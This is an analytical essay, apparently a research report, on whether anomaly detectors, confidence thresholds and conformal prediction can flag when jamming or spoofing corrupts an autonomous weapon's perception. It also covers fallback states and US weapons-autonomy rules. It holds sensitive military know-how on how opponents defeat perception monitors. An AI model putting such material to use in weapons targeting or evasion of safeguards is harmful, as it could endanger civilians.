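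A classifier's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an input is unusual. It can be low for a photograph from the training distribution that shows several objects, because more than one label fits. Yet the networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which fit none of the labels, as they were about ordinary photographs.

A short calculation shows why knowing the training data is not enough. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the probability density of a reading under the training distribution, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ its density under the foreign one, and $\pi$ the share of foreign readings. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a reading is foreign are

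$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} .$$

In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar readings average 0, foreign ones average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the foreign density to the familiar density at a reading $x$ is then $e^{2x-2}$. A reading of +3 is 55 times as likely under the foreign distribution as under the familiar one, while a reading of −3 is about 3,000 times as likely under the familiar distribution. Yet +3 and −3 are equally rare among familiar readings, so an alarm built only on the familiar distribution treats them the same.

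Some reported failures have a simpler cause, such as a faulty test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 0.326 to a test that counted memos as unfamiliar documents although the network had trained on them. Once Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the same detector reached 0.911. But the corrected tests also support the main argument. A linear classifier that had labelled examples of the unfamiliar data separated it from familiar data with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched this.

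### Does the argument hold for jamming?

Noise jamming changes the signal but not the object, whereas the dog among the cats is a new object. For such signal changes, Li and colleagues suggest that many users would be better served by networks that work well on noisy images than by networks that only flag them. They add that engineers design and train networks to give the same output despite these changes, so using the output to detect them conflicts with that aim.

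This is good advice for light jamming, but once the jamming has removed the information, a warning is the only useful output.

The case against detection is also weaker for noise than for new objects. A network that never had to separate dogs from cats can use the same features for both, but blank or noisy inputs often leave a clear trace, as Hong and Quan's black images and the pure noise in the Navy and Air Force study did. In the formula, $p_{\text{out}}$ is unknown for "any object that might turn up", but engineers have good models of receiver noise, and a CFAR detector already relies on one.

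The same applies to adding a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. They found that the extra class worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice. They write that such examples need a common structure and must represent what the network will meet later. Broadband noise meets these conditions far better than objects in general do, but an opponent can still choose a waveform that the examples left out.

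Training a network to be uncertain can make it less accurate. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about photographs of unfamiliar objects, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. Hein and colleagues trained on noise images instead and avoided this loss on clean photographs, but they did not report accuracy on noisy photographs of known objects. That accuracy is what matters for a jammed sensor, because the network has to be uncertain about pure noise but still identify a target that remains recognisable.

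For spoofing, the argument holds in full, because a false echo that matches real ones also has their features.

### Newer distances, scored on errors

Defenders of feature distances reply that much of the poor record comes from crude distances. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the ordinary Mahalanobis score depends heavily on the length of the feature vector. Images with little variation, such as a plain black one, often produce short vectors, and in many networks a short vector gets a low distance, however strange the image is. Their remedy is to scale every feature vector to length one before computing the distance:

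$$\hat{h} = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. Averaged over 44 networks, the new distance cut the share of unfamiliar images that also passed from 42.5% to 34.9%. The improvement was much larger on 17 sets of synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours, where a detector failed a set if it let through 10% or more of the images. On three networks, the old distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of these sets, while the new one failed none. Rainey and colleagues' detector also scaled its features to length one, which may help explain its perfect score on noise.

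So a good distance measure can recognise an empty signal. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) found that recognising errors is harder. It compared 20 scores on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and on two collections of unusual pictures. AUROC here measures how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
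|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.4559 | 0.8021 | 0.7857 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

On ViT-B/16, both Mahalanobis distances did worse than chance, so inputs the network got wrong tended to lie closer to the training classes than inputs it got right. Plain confidence beat all three distances on every network.

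CANARY is Shin and Kim's own method, and it looks for what confidence leaves out. It removes the main directions of the feature space, which mostly separate the classes and so repeat what confidence already measures. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class, counting only images that the network classified correctly. It then converts this distance and the confidence into percentiles, $s_r$ and $s_m$, and combines them:

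$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

The weight $w$, tuned on clean images, was between 0.70 and 0.95, so confidence contributed most of the score. Across five networks, CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of 385 tests. But the gains were small, from 0.0008 on ViT-B/16 to 0.0088 on EfficientNet-B4.

Combining scores carelessly can make error detection worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports a small test on clean photographs in which confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.923, and distance from the predicted class's average did so with 0.822. Adding that distance to a combination of confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. The test used one network and no corrupted images, so it is weak evidence about jamming, but it agrees with the larger study.

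Softmax confidence looks better in these results than in the Bosch radar tests, but the two findings are compatible. Shin and Kim computed each AUROC within a set of images that all had the same corruption at the same strength, then averaged the results. A high AUROC means that confidence ranked the answers well within each set. If noise raises the confidence of wrong answers from 0.6 to 0.85 and that of right answers from 0.9 to 0.95, the ranking stays the same, but a threshold of 0.8 no longer rejects the wrong answers.

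### Interference that covers part of the image

Whether a detector responds to partial interference also depends on what the interference looks like. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods, mostly on medical images with marks that were absent from training. On a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although black looks less like the lesions. The network's features vary strongly with colour even on ordinary images, and the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions that vary a lot, so a difference in colour adds little to the score.

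This effect impaired feature distances more than scores based on the network's output. Colour charts that covered more than a tenth of the image were easy to detect whatever their colour. By analogy, a detector should respond to a laser that floods the image, but may miss a small spot over the one part that identifies the vehicle.

Interference can also hide a new object from the detector, because fog or sensor noise that affects known and unknown objects alike makes everything look unfamiliar. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that under these conditions, detectors that rely on the training distribution drop to an AUROC of around 0.5 at telling unknown objects from known ones. The paper's method adapts to the changed conditions as images arrive and gains at least 9 percentage points on ImageNet photographs, but it works on batches of images that share the same disturbance.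 A jammer that switches on and off would make such batches hard to collect.

### Using two thresholds

An engineer can measure unfamiliarity and doubt separately. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if the input looks familiar enough and the confidence is high enough. They score the result with F1, which rewards accepting right answers and penalises accepting wrong ones or rejecting right ones. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, the best choice of second score raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 when the images were similar to it.

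The method picks the best pair of thresholds for each test set and can switch either one off, so its score cannot fall below that of either threshold alone. In a more realistic trial, the researchers chose the thresholds on one kind of unfamiliar image and applied them to another. The pair still beat confidence alone, with an F1 of 26.0 against 24.4, but the best thresholds for the new images would have reached 31.9.

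All the unfamiliar images in these tests showed objects outside the network's classes, so rejecting them never discarded a right answer, but rejecting unfamiliar inputs under partial jamming would discard some. A designer could loosen the familiarity threshold until it rejected only inputs that resemble pure noise, and use a confidence score recalibrated on jammed data to judge the partly jammed ones. None of these studies tested that arrangement on a radar or a jammed camera. A convincing false echo would pass both checks anyway. Shin and Kim acknowledge the same limitation in CANARY, which cannot detect an input that is typical of the wrong class.

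## Can an alarm threshold be trusted against an opponent?

An alarm threshold can be trusted only for interference that resembles the data used to set it. Engineers have to set the threshold before they know what interference the weapon will meet, and an opponent can choose the interference afterwards. This problem applies even to a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones very well, because the score still needs a threshold to trigger an alarm.

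### The same monitor under heavier jamming

A hypothetical monitor catches 95% of errors and rejects 30% of right answers. If 20% of the network's answers are wrong, then out of 1,000 answers the monitor accepts 10 of the 200 wrong ones and 560 of the 800 right ones, so 1.8% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Suppose jamming makes 80% of the answers wrong, while the monitor works as well as before. Out of 1,000 answers, the monitor accepts 40 of the 800 wrong ones and 140 of the 200 right ones, so 22% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the jamming also cuts the share of errors the monitor catches from 95% to 60%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 70%.

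In general, if a share $e$ of all answers is wrong, and the monitor catches a share $c$ of the errors and rejects a share $r$ of the right answers, then

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are wrong} = \frac{(1-c)\,e}{(1-c)\,e + (1-r)(1-e)} .$$

*Conformal Thinking* (2026), a paper on how long language models should reason before answering, derives the same formula and notes that a filter does harm when $c$ is smaller than $r$. This happened to the logits monitor in the runway tests of Dario and colleagues. Under the strongest noise, 88.6% of the answers the monitor accepted were wrong, compared with 81.6% of answers when no monitor was used.

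### Five looks at one target

A weapon often observes its target more than once, so a designer could require the monitor to accept five answers in a row. If the five observations were independent, the probability of an error passing all five would be 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million.

They are unlikely to be independent when the same jammer, sensor and network are involved each time. As a simple model, let all five looks have the same outcome in a share $\rho$ of cases and be independent in the rest. Then $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two looks, and an error that passes a single look with probability $m$ passes all five with probability

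$$\rho\, m + (1-\rho)\, m^5 .$$

The table applies this to the illustrative monitor, with 80% of the network's answers wrong.

| | Errors that pass | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 5% | 30% | 22% |
| Five looks, correlation 0.8 | 4% | 41% | 21% |
| Five looks, correlation 0.5 | 2.5% | 57% | 19% |
| Five independent looks | 0.00003% | 83% | 0.0007% |

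At a correlation of 0.8, four extra looks reduce accepted errors by only a fifth. They also reject more correct answers, so the accepted answers are hardly more reliable than after one look.

Correlation also makes test results look more precise than they are. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested a terrain classifier for search-and-rescue (SAR) robots in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*. They cut 124 test images into more than 19,000 patches. Their confidence intervals became about three times as wide when they accounted for similarities between patches from the same image. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so nine patches provided about as much information as one independent patch.

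### Choosing a threshold without the threat

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured how much it helps to know the threat in advance. They tested four monitors in much the same set-up as Guérin and colleagues, with nine threats ranging from unfamiliar objects to adversarial attacks. For each threat, they chose the threshold using either ordinary images alone or ordinary images plus examples of that threat, of the other eight, or of all nine.

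Thresholds were best when set using ordinary images plus examples of the actual threat, so designers without such examples could not expect comparable results. Using ordinary images alone was better overall than adding the other eight threats, and once those eight were included, adding the actual threat made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues suggest that unrelated threats spread out the scores of both right and wrong answers, which moves the threshold away from the best setting for any one threat. They propose using narrower families of threats but did not test this. For a radar, such a family might be several kinds of noise jamming.

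The rule for picking the best threshold mattered too. Optimising F1 led to thresholds that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 trials. The researchers got more balanced results with the geometric mean,

$$\sqrt{\text{share of errors caught} \times \text{share of right answers accepted}},$$

which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

Newer monitors still often use no examples of the threat. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *ReAP* (2026) calibrate failure alarms for robots on successful runs only. The method in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* guarantees a limit on false alarms in successful runs, but not on missed failures. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains that normal data are enough to set the false alarm rate, but balancing that rate against missed detections requires examples of abnormal data.

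At the same false alarm rate, a monitor can miss few errors or most of them, depending on the interference. Suppose its scores on right answers are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 then gives a false alarm rate of 5%. If one kind of interference produces errors that average 3 on this score, with the same spread, the monitor misses 9% of them. If another kind produces errors that average 1, it misses 74%.

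Even without an opponent, a detector's false alarm rate can differ from the intended rate. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that detectors calibrated on their training data raised 1.94 times as many false alarms as intended, because new data from the same source differed slightly from the training data.

A fixed threshold might still work if the network's confidence fell by the right amount as its evidence disappeared. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cut the video frames given to a model from 18 to 6. At one fixed threshold, the share of questions the model answered fell from 87.7% to 78.7%, while its error rate on those it answered rose only from 17.9% to 18.2%. The paper presents this as too small a response to losing two thirds of the frames, but a steady error rate is a good result for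 an alarm. However, the remaining frames were undamaged. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that on corrupted photographs, abstention got worse at separating easy inputs from hard ones as the corruption increased.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of classes and sets the threshold so that the list contains the correct class at a chosen rate. Suppose engineers want 90% and have 99 labelled images that the classifier did not train on. They score each image as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. They sort the 99 scores and use the 90th smallest, say 0.6, as the threshold. For a new image, the software lists every class whose score is at most 0.6, which means a probability of at least 0.4.

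If the classifier gives 94% to "truck", the list contains only "truck". If it gives 50% to "truck" and 45% to "bus", the list contains both. If it gives a third to each of three classes, the list is empty. A designer can accept lists with exactly one class and raise an alarm for any other list.

The guarantee for a list $C(X)$ and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$ is

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha ,$$

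where $Y$ is the correct class. The proof is short. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is low enough for the correct class to be on the list. The argument works for any network, even a bad one.

It requires the 100 images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. A jammed image among 99 clean ones is not exchangeable with the others, because jamming tends to lower the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, which moves the new image's score towards the top of the ranking. If jamming makes the classifier give an image of a truck 2% for "truck" and 94% for "tank", the list contains only "tank", and the designer's rule accepts it.

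Even on clean data, the guarantee is only an average over all inputs, so the 10% of lists that miss the right class could all be one-class lists, which are the ones the weapon acts on. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) adds that a change in the class proportions is enough to break the guarantee, even if each class looks the same as before. A weapon calibrated on equal numbers of tanks and trucks may encounter a very different mix in the field.

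### Coverage on corrupted images

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, measured how far results fall short of the guarantee. They calibrated on clean photographs with a target of 90%, then tested on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. The classifier chose among 1,000 classes. The table shows how often the list contained the right class and how many classes the list contained on average.

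| Correction | Mild corruption | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7%, 2.7 classes | 58.7%, 3.3 classes | 29.8%, 3.3 classes |
| Likelihood ratios | 84.0%, 5.3 | 71.7%, 12.7 | 48.2%, 29.4 |
| Entropy scaling | 96.6%, 42.4 | 93.7%, 119.3 | 86.1%, 282.0 |
| Optimal transport | 94.8%, 29.4 | 93.5%, 123.3 | 84.0%, 265.5 |
| Best threshold for the corrupted images | 89.8%, 10.7 | 89.9%, 80.1 | 89.7%, 338.6 |

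Without correction, the lists under severe corruption were nearly as short as those under mild corruption, which indicated similar confidence, but 70% of them did not contain the right class.

The corrections use unlabelled corrupted images. Likelihood ratios give more weight to calibration images that resemble the corrupted ones. Entropy scaling lengthens the lists when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. Correia and Louizos's own method, optimal transport, reweights the calibration scores to match the scores the corrupted images could have.

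Entropy scaling and optimal transport restored most of the coverage, but only with lists of more than 260 classes under severe corruption. Lists that long are useless for identifying a target, but they work quite well as an alarm because they plainly show that the network is very uncertain. Even the best threshold for the severely corrupted images required lists of 339 classes, so better calibration would not have produced a usable identification.

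The practical obstacle is collecting the unlabelled images. Correia and Louizos used 300 from each type of corruption and saw useful gains with 30. A weapon would have to collect them under the jamming being assessed, and the jamming would have to stay the same in the meantime. Correia and Louizos also warn that their correction can make coverage worse when the data have barely changed.

Empty lists can act as an alarm without any correction. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports that thresholds from clean images gave an empty list for 75.7% of photographs at the strongest contrast corruption and 49.7% at the strongest defocus blur. But under that blur, only 22.9% of all lists contained the right class and 27.4% named only wrong classes, so more than half of the lists that raised no alarm were wrong.

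### Repairs that need feedback or a margin

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the permitted miss rate after each answer. With a target of $\alpha$ and a step size of $\gamma$, the rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last list missed the right class and 0 if it did not. In the tests by Argüello Ron and colleagues, this was the only method that kept its coverage within one percentage point of every target on real images and still gave useful lists. Ordinary conformal prediction listed all five classes for every patch, because most of the calibration scores were at the maximum.

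The rule needs the right answer after each prediction, and a weapon rarely has it before it acts. With a target miss rate of 10% and the study's step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.9 percentage points. If jamming starts when the permitted rate is 10%, it takes twelve misses in a row to bring it below zero, at which point the software lists every class. *ASAT* (2025) describes a monitor that updates both its score and its threshold, but the monitor relies on human feedback, which a drone with a jammed radio link cannot receive.

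*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) analyses a repair that needs no feedback. Engineers add a margin to the threshold, and the guarantee then holds for every change that moves the scores by no more than that margin, whoever causes it. In the example with a threshold of 0.6, a margin of 0.2 puts every class with a probability of at least 0.2 on the list. But jamming that lowers the truck's probability from 0.94 to 0.02 moves its score by 0.92, and any margin above 0.4 puts every class on every list, even for clear pictures. The margin can therefore protect against weak interference, but a margin large enough for strong interference would always leave the weapon without an answer.

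Recalibration works well when designers can obtain labelled examples of the new conditions. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, recalibrating on 1,000 images from a new source restored the coverage guarantee. Recalibrating on recordings of a known jammer could do the same for that jammer.

### Estimating the error rate without labels

If the weapon could detect that its network's error rate had risen from 20% to 80%, it could stop relying on the illustrative monitor. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate this rate from a radar detector's outputs alone.

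The obvious estimate of the error rate is 1 minus the average confidence. Zang and colleagues prove that no assumed set of labels could give a lower estimate under their distance measure. Their method instead compares the outputs with the class proportions in the training data. Suppose half of the training echoes were targets and half were clutter. In rough seas, the detector labels 90 of 100 echoes as clutter and 10 as targets, all with 95% confidence. The average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 5%. Their method assigns 50 "target" and 50 "clutter" labels to the outputs so that the average distance between output and label is as small as possible. Sixty outputs keep the label the detector gave them, at a distance of 0.05 each, and 40 get the opposite label, at 0.95 each. The average distance is 0.41, so the estimated error rate is 41%. If half of the echoes are targets, the true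 rate must be at least 40%.

A refined version counts how many of these costs exceed a limit, which the researchers set on labelled validation data. They tested both versions on recordings from a coastal radar in Shandong, China, made over four days in November 2022. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording of about a minute, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70. With two classes, the refined estimate was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, against 32 for average confidence. With five classes, the errors were 6.2 and 38 points. (The averages give equal weight to low and high true error rates.)

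These are large improvements, but the method assumes that the class proportions have not changed. If only 5 of 100 echoes are now targets and the detector labels all 100 correctly with 95% confidence, the estimated error rate is still about 46%. An opponent controls how many targets and decoys appear, so this assumption is least likely to hold in combat.

Zang and colleagues also point out that the method cannot detect errors that leave the proportions of targets and clutter in the detector's output unchanged. If the detector mistakes 25 of 50 targets for clutter and 25 of 50 clutter echoes for targets, half of its answers are wrong, but the estimate stays at 5%.

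The recordings contained changing sea clutter but no jamming. Noise that hid every target would shift the detector's outputs towards clutter, and the method should detect that shift. But the method estimates an error rate for a whole batch of echoes, so it can give a reason to distrust the detector but can't show which echoes the detector misclassified.

### When the opponent chooses the interference

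An opponent's interference, unlike the weather, may depend on where a monitor's threshold lies. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of errors under nine kinds of interference and 20% under a tenth. If all ten are equally common, it catches 91% of errors on average. If an opponent discovers the tenth and uses nothing else, 80% of errors pass. Against an opponent, the worst result in a test is therefore more informative than the average.

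Weapons of the same type may all carry the same network and alarm threshold, so interference that gets past one weapon's monitor will probably get past the others. Firing more weapons, like taking more sensor readings, therefore adds little protection.

Dang and colleagues tested deliberate attacks, but the attacks targeted only the network, not the monitor. Nobody chose the corruptions in the conformal tests or the sea clutter in the radar test to get past an alarm. All of these results therefore probably overstate how well an alarm would work against a capable opponent.

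A threshold still restricts the opponent, because the interference has to cause an error while staying within the monitor's limits. A limit on the noise level, for instance, rules out simply transmitting more power. The opponent may also have few chances to find out which attempts worked.

Monitors that learn while they operate can also gradually come to treat interference as normal data. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a defence in which the monitor adds an example to its reference data only if the evidence for it exceeds a fixed limit, and earlier additions cannot influence that evidence. This bounds the rate of wrong additions even if an opponent picks the examples, but it does not ensure that the monitor will detect a new kind of jamming.

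When a monitor misses no errors in a test, the result only puts an upper limit on its miss rate, and that limit depends on how many of the errors were independent. If a monitor catches all of $n$ independent errors, its true miss rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the image-statistics monitor in the runway tests caught all of roughly 1,800 errors, which would put its miss rate below 0.2% if the errors were independent. But the images showed only 79 runways. If all images of one runway succeed or fail together, the limit is about 4%.

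Both limits apply only to Gaussian noise at the strength tested. Under medium frosted blur, the same monitor and threshold missed 85% of the errors, and no number of further trials with Gaussian noise would have revealed this.

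## What should a weapon do when its perception cannot be trusted?

For most weapons, the best rule is to withdraw permission to strike as soon as a monitor raises an alarm about the weapon's perception, and to restore it only when fresh evidence from an independent source supports the target. The rule spares some real targets, and it does nothing when the monitor misses an error. It also doesn't determine what the weapon should do after losing permission. That depends on its speed, its fuel, what lies below it and whether it can still reach an operator, so no single fail-safe state suits every weapon.

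### A munition cannot pull over

A car whose cameras fail can brake and stay stopped at the roadside without any perception, but a munition in flight keeps moving until it hits something. Disarming the warhead removes only part of the danger, because a 45-kilogram munition at 300 metres per second still has about 2 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly what half a kilogram of TNT releases.

Most of a weapon's fallback states depend on something that jamming may have taken away, and each state can itself cause harm.

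| State | What it needs | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the launcher | An alarm before firing | The target escapes or attacks first |
| Fly on without arming | A fuze that is still in its safe setting | Damage on impact, and an unexploded warhead on the ground |
| Divert to an empty area | A trustworthy position and enough range | With a false position, the munition comes down somewhere else |
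| Loiter | The ability to circle, and fuel | Enemy fire may hit the weapon, and it needs another fallback when the fuel runs out |
| Self-destruct in the air | A working fuze and enough height | Fragments fall on whoever is below |
| Ask the operator | A working link and time to answer | The target escapes during the delay, or the operator approves a false one |

Aborting ends the attack but does not settle where the munition comes down, so an abort has to lead into one of these states.

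A fast weapon has few fallbacks. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and recognises its target from 3 kilometres away has ten seconds until impact, so engineers have to choose its fallback before launch. A loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, might fly at a tenth of that speed and have 20 minutes of battery left. It can turn away, look again from another side, try to contact the operator, and use its last few minutes to reach an empty field. But if an opponent is spoofing GPS, it may fly to the wrong field.

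### What the rules require

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive does not specify which fallback state the weapon should then enter.

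The directive also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Its definition of failure explicitly covers jamming, spoofing and decoys. This is broader than the faults Stolte and colleagues had in mind, because a network that misreads a jammed image has failed under the directive even if every component works. Under the same definition, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean never engaging, so the directive does not require a weapon to hold fire at every alarm. The directive sets no figure for what is acceptable.

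Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They must also approve a weapon again if the countermeasures its designers expect change substantially. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Homing missiles are also exempt if firing procedures maximize the chance that the seeker has only the chosen targets in view when it switches on. Spoofing can undermine that condition. If a false GPS signal takes the missile 2 kilometres off course, its seeker switches on over different objects.

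The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of such waivers (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

According to an article by the independent researcher Burak Oktenli for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the department's more detailed testing manual, 5000.101, calls for operational tests of AI-enabled systems under electronic attack and with adversarial inputs. He writes that it also calls for testers to explore degraded and failed states throughout the system's life.

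The UK's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI across defence, implements five ethical principles, one of which is that systems must be reliable, robust and secure. A UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed in 2023 that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the US directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the task as a rewrite. The deadline passed on 3 September, and press coverage up to early December mentions no new version, though one may exist. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hasty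 revision could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

Even the 2023 text relies on unfinished work, because it refers to the department's plan for responsible AI for its definition of "robust AI". *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that government auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts.

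### When no alarm goes off

The duty to end an engagement takes effect only if something detects that the weapon can no longer attack as intended, and a confident wrong output doesn't reveal this. Suppose jamming makes a network label a bus as a tank with 94% confidence, and the monitor accepts the label. Tanks are permitted targets and the confidence is above the required threshold, so the weapon attacks the bus. Even if its abort procedure is flawless, nothing triggers it.

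A limit on area can fail in the same way. Suppose a commander allows strikes inside a square 4 kilometres across, with sides running north-south and east-west, and spoofing shifts the weapon's computed position 5 kilometres east. Whenever the software places the weapon inside the square, the weapon is actually at least a kilometre outside it.

Other limits work without an alarm. A timer that ends the search after ten minutes needs only a clock that does not rely on GPS. If a commander also confines the search to uninhabited desert, a wrong output can do less harm even if every monitor misses it. But confining the search this way rules out the crowded places where an army may most want the weapon.

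### The case for each response to an alarm

Once an alarm has gone off, the simplest response is to hold fire. A wrong strike can't be undone, but an army can often attack a target it passed up later. A rule with no exceptions is also easy to verify, the quality Littlewood and Rushby wanted in a backup. But the rule can also stop a weapon from firing when its perception is correct. In the runway tests, even weak noise made the image-statistics monitor reject almost every image, most of which the detector had read correctly.

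Withdrawing a weapon's permissions in stages keeps it more useful. Oktenli proposes separate conditions for each kind of action. A weapon that can no longer identify targets loses permission to strike, but it may still navigate, track an object, move to a better position or return to a designated area. A weapon with several independent sensors might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target on its own but need outside confirmation for others.

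Others want a person to make every decision to use lethal force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep that authority with humans. A person can draw on knowledge that the network lacks, such as where friendly troops are, can decide that an object fits none of the network's categories, and can be held responsible afterwards.

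The case for letting a weapon carry on is that an army whose weapons stop whenever they meet interference could lose most of its firepower in the battles where it needs it most. Drones fly about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS. CSIS wants American forces to gain experience with more autonomy in training and exercises, and argues that Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in combat. It does not propose that weapons ignore alarms from their own sensors. The case for carrying on is most convincing for an interceptor that protects a ship from an incoming missile, because holding fire may mean losing the ship.

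### Does holding fire give an opponent a sanctuary?

If weapons hold fire when jammed, an opponent can protect an area by jamming it. How much this protects the area depends on how well the weapons would have performed if they had fired.

Take the hypothetical monitor from the discussion of thresholds, which catches 95% of errors and rejects 30% of right answers, under jamming that makes 80% of the network's answers wrong. Assume that every answer is "tank" and that accepting it leads to a strike. Out of 1,000 answers, the three simplest rules give these results:

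| Rule | Tanks struck | Tanks missed | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the monitor | 200 | 0 | 800 |
| Strike only if the monitor accepts | 140 | 60 | 40 |
| Never strike under jamming | 0 | 200 | 0 |

A weapon that follows the monitor's warnings misses 60 tanks but avoids 760 wrong strikes. This creates only a small sanctuary for tanks, because most of the strikes it withholds would have been wrong. A strict rule against striking under any jamming creates a much larger sanctuary, especially under weak interference, which is easier for an opponent to produce and leaves most of the network's answers right.

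A rule that requires a person to approve each strike gives an opponent the most protection, because the opponent can stop every strike by cutting the radio link, without interfering with the sensor. Designers add autonomy to deal with the loss of that link. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes weapons that normally have an operator but can continue alone if the connection fails, within limits that people set in advance.

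Oktenli answers the sanctuary objection by pointing out that the opponent is already attacking the sensors and the link. Leaving the weapon's permissions unchanged does not defeat that attack, and it allows strikes on bad evidence. He proposes planning a reduced mode before the mission so that the weapon does something useful while it waits.

The reduced mode works well for a drone with 20 minutes of battery, which can follow a suspected tank and strike when the jamming stops. It does little for a missile with ten seconds left. Even the drone leaves the tank unharmed while the jamming lasts, so the reduced mode limits the protection that jamming gives but doesn't remove it. Jamming continuously does put the opponent at some risk, because a jammer that transmits all the time is easier to locate than one that transmits now and then.

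A weapon that carries on despite alarms about its perception gives the opponent a chance to cause a wrong strike. According to his office, Senator Gallego asked the Pentagon whether it has assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons so that allies withdraw the use of their bases or the right to fly over their territory. Against an opponent who tries this, ignoring alarms could do more harm than the sanctuary it prevents.

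### Can a person judge better from the same data?

Suppose the monitor has accepted 140 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and an operator who sees only the label and the confidence reviews all 180. If the operator rejects a tenth of the strikes out of general caution, right and wrong alike, 126 right strikes and 36 wrong ones go ahead, and the share of wrong strikes stays at 22%.

Suppose the operator now gets a picture from a second sensor that the jamming does not reach. If this helps the operator reject 80% of the wrong answers while also rejecting 5% of the right ones, 133 right strikes and 8 wrong ones go ahead, and the share of wrong strikes drops to 6%. The gain comes from the extra evidence, so software that compared the two sensors might achieve some of it without a person.

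People can usually tell when a picture is only noise, so an operator who sees the raw image could catch the crudest of the confident wrong outputs. The operator would not catch a good decoy, because it looks like a tank to a person too.

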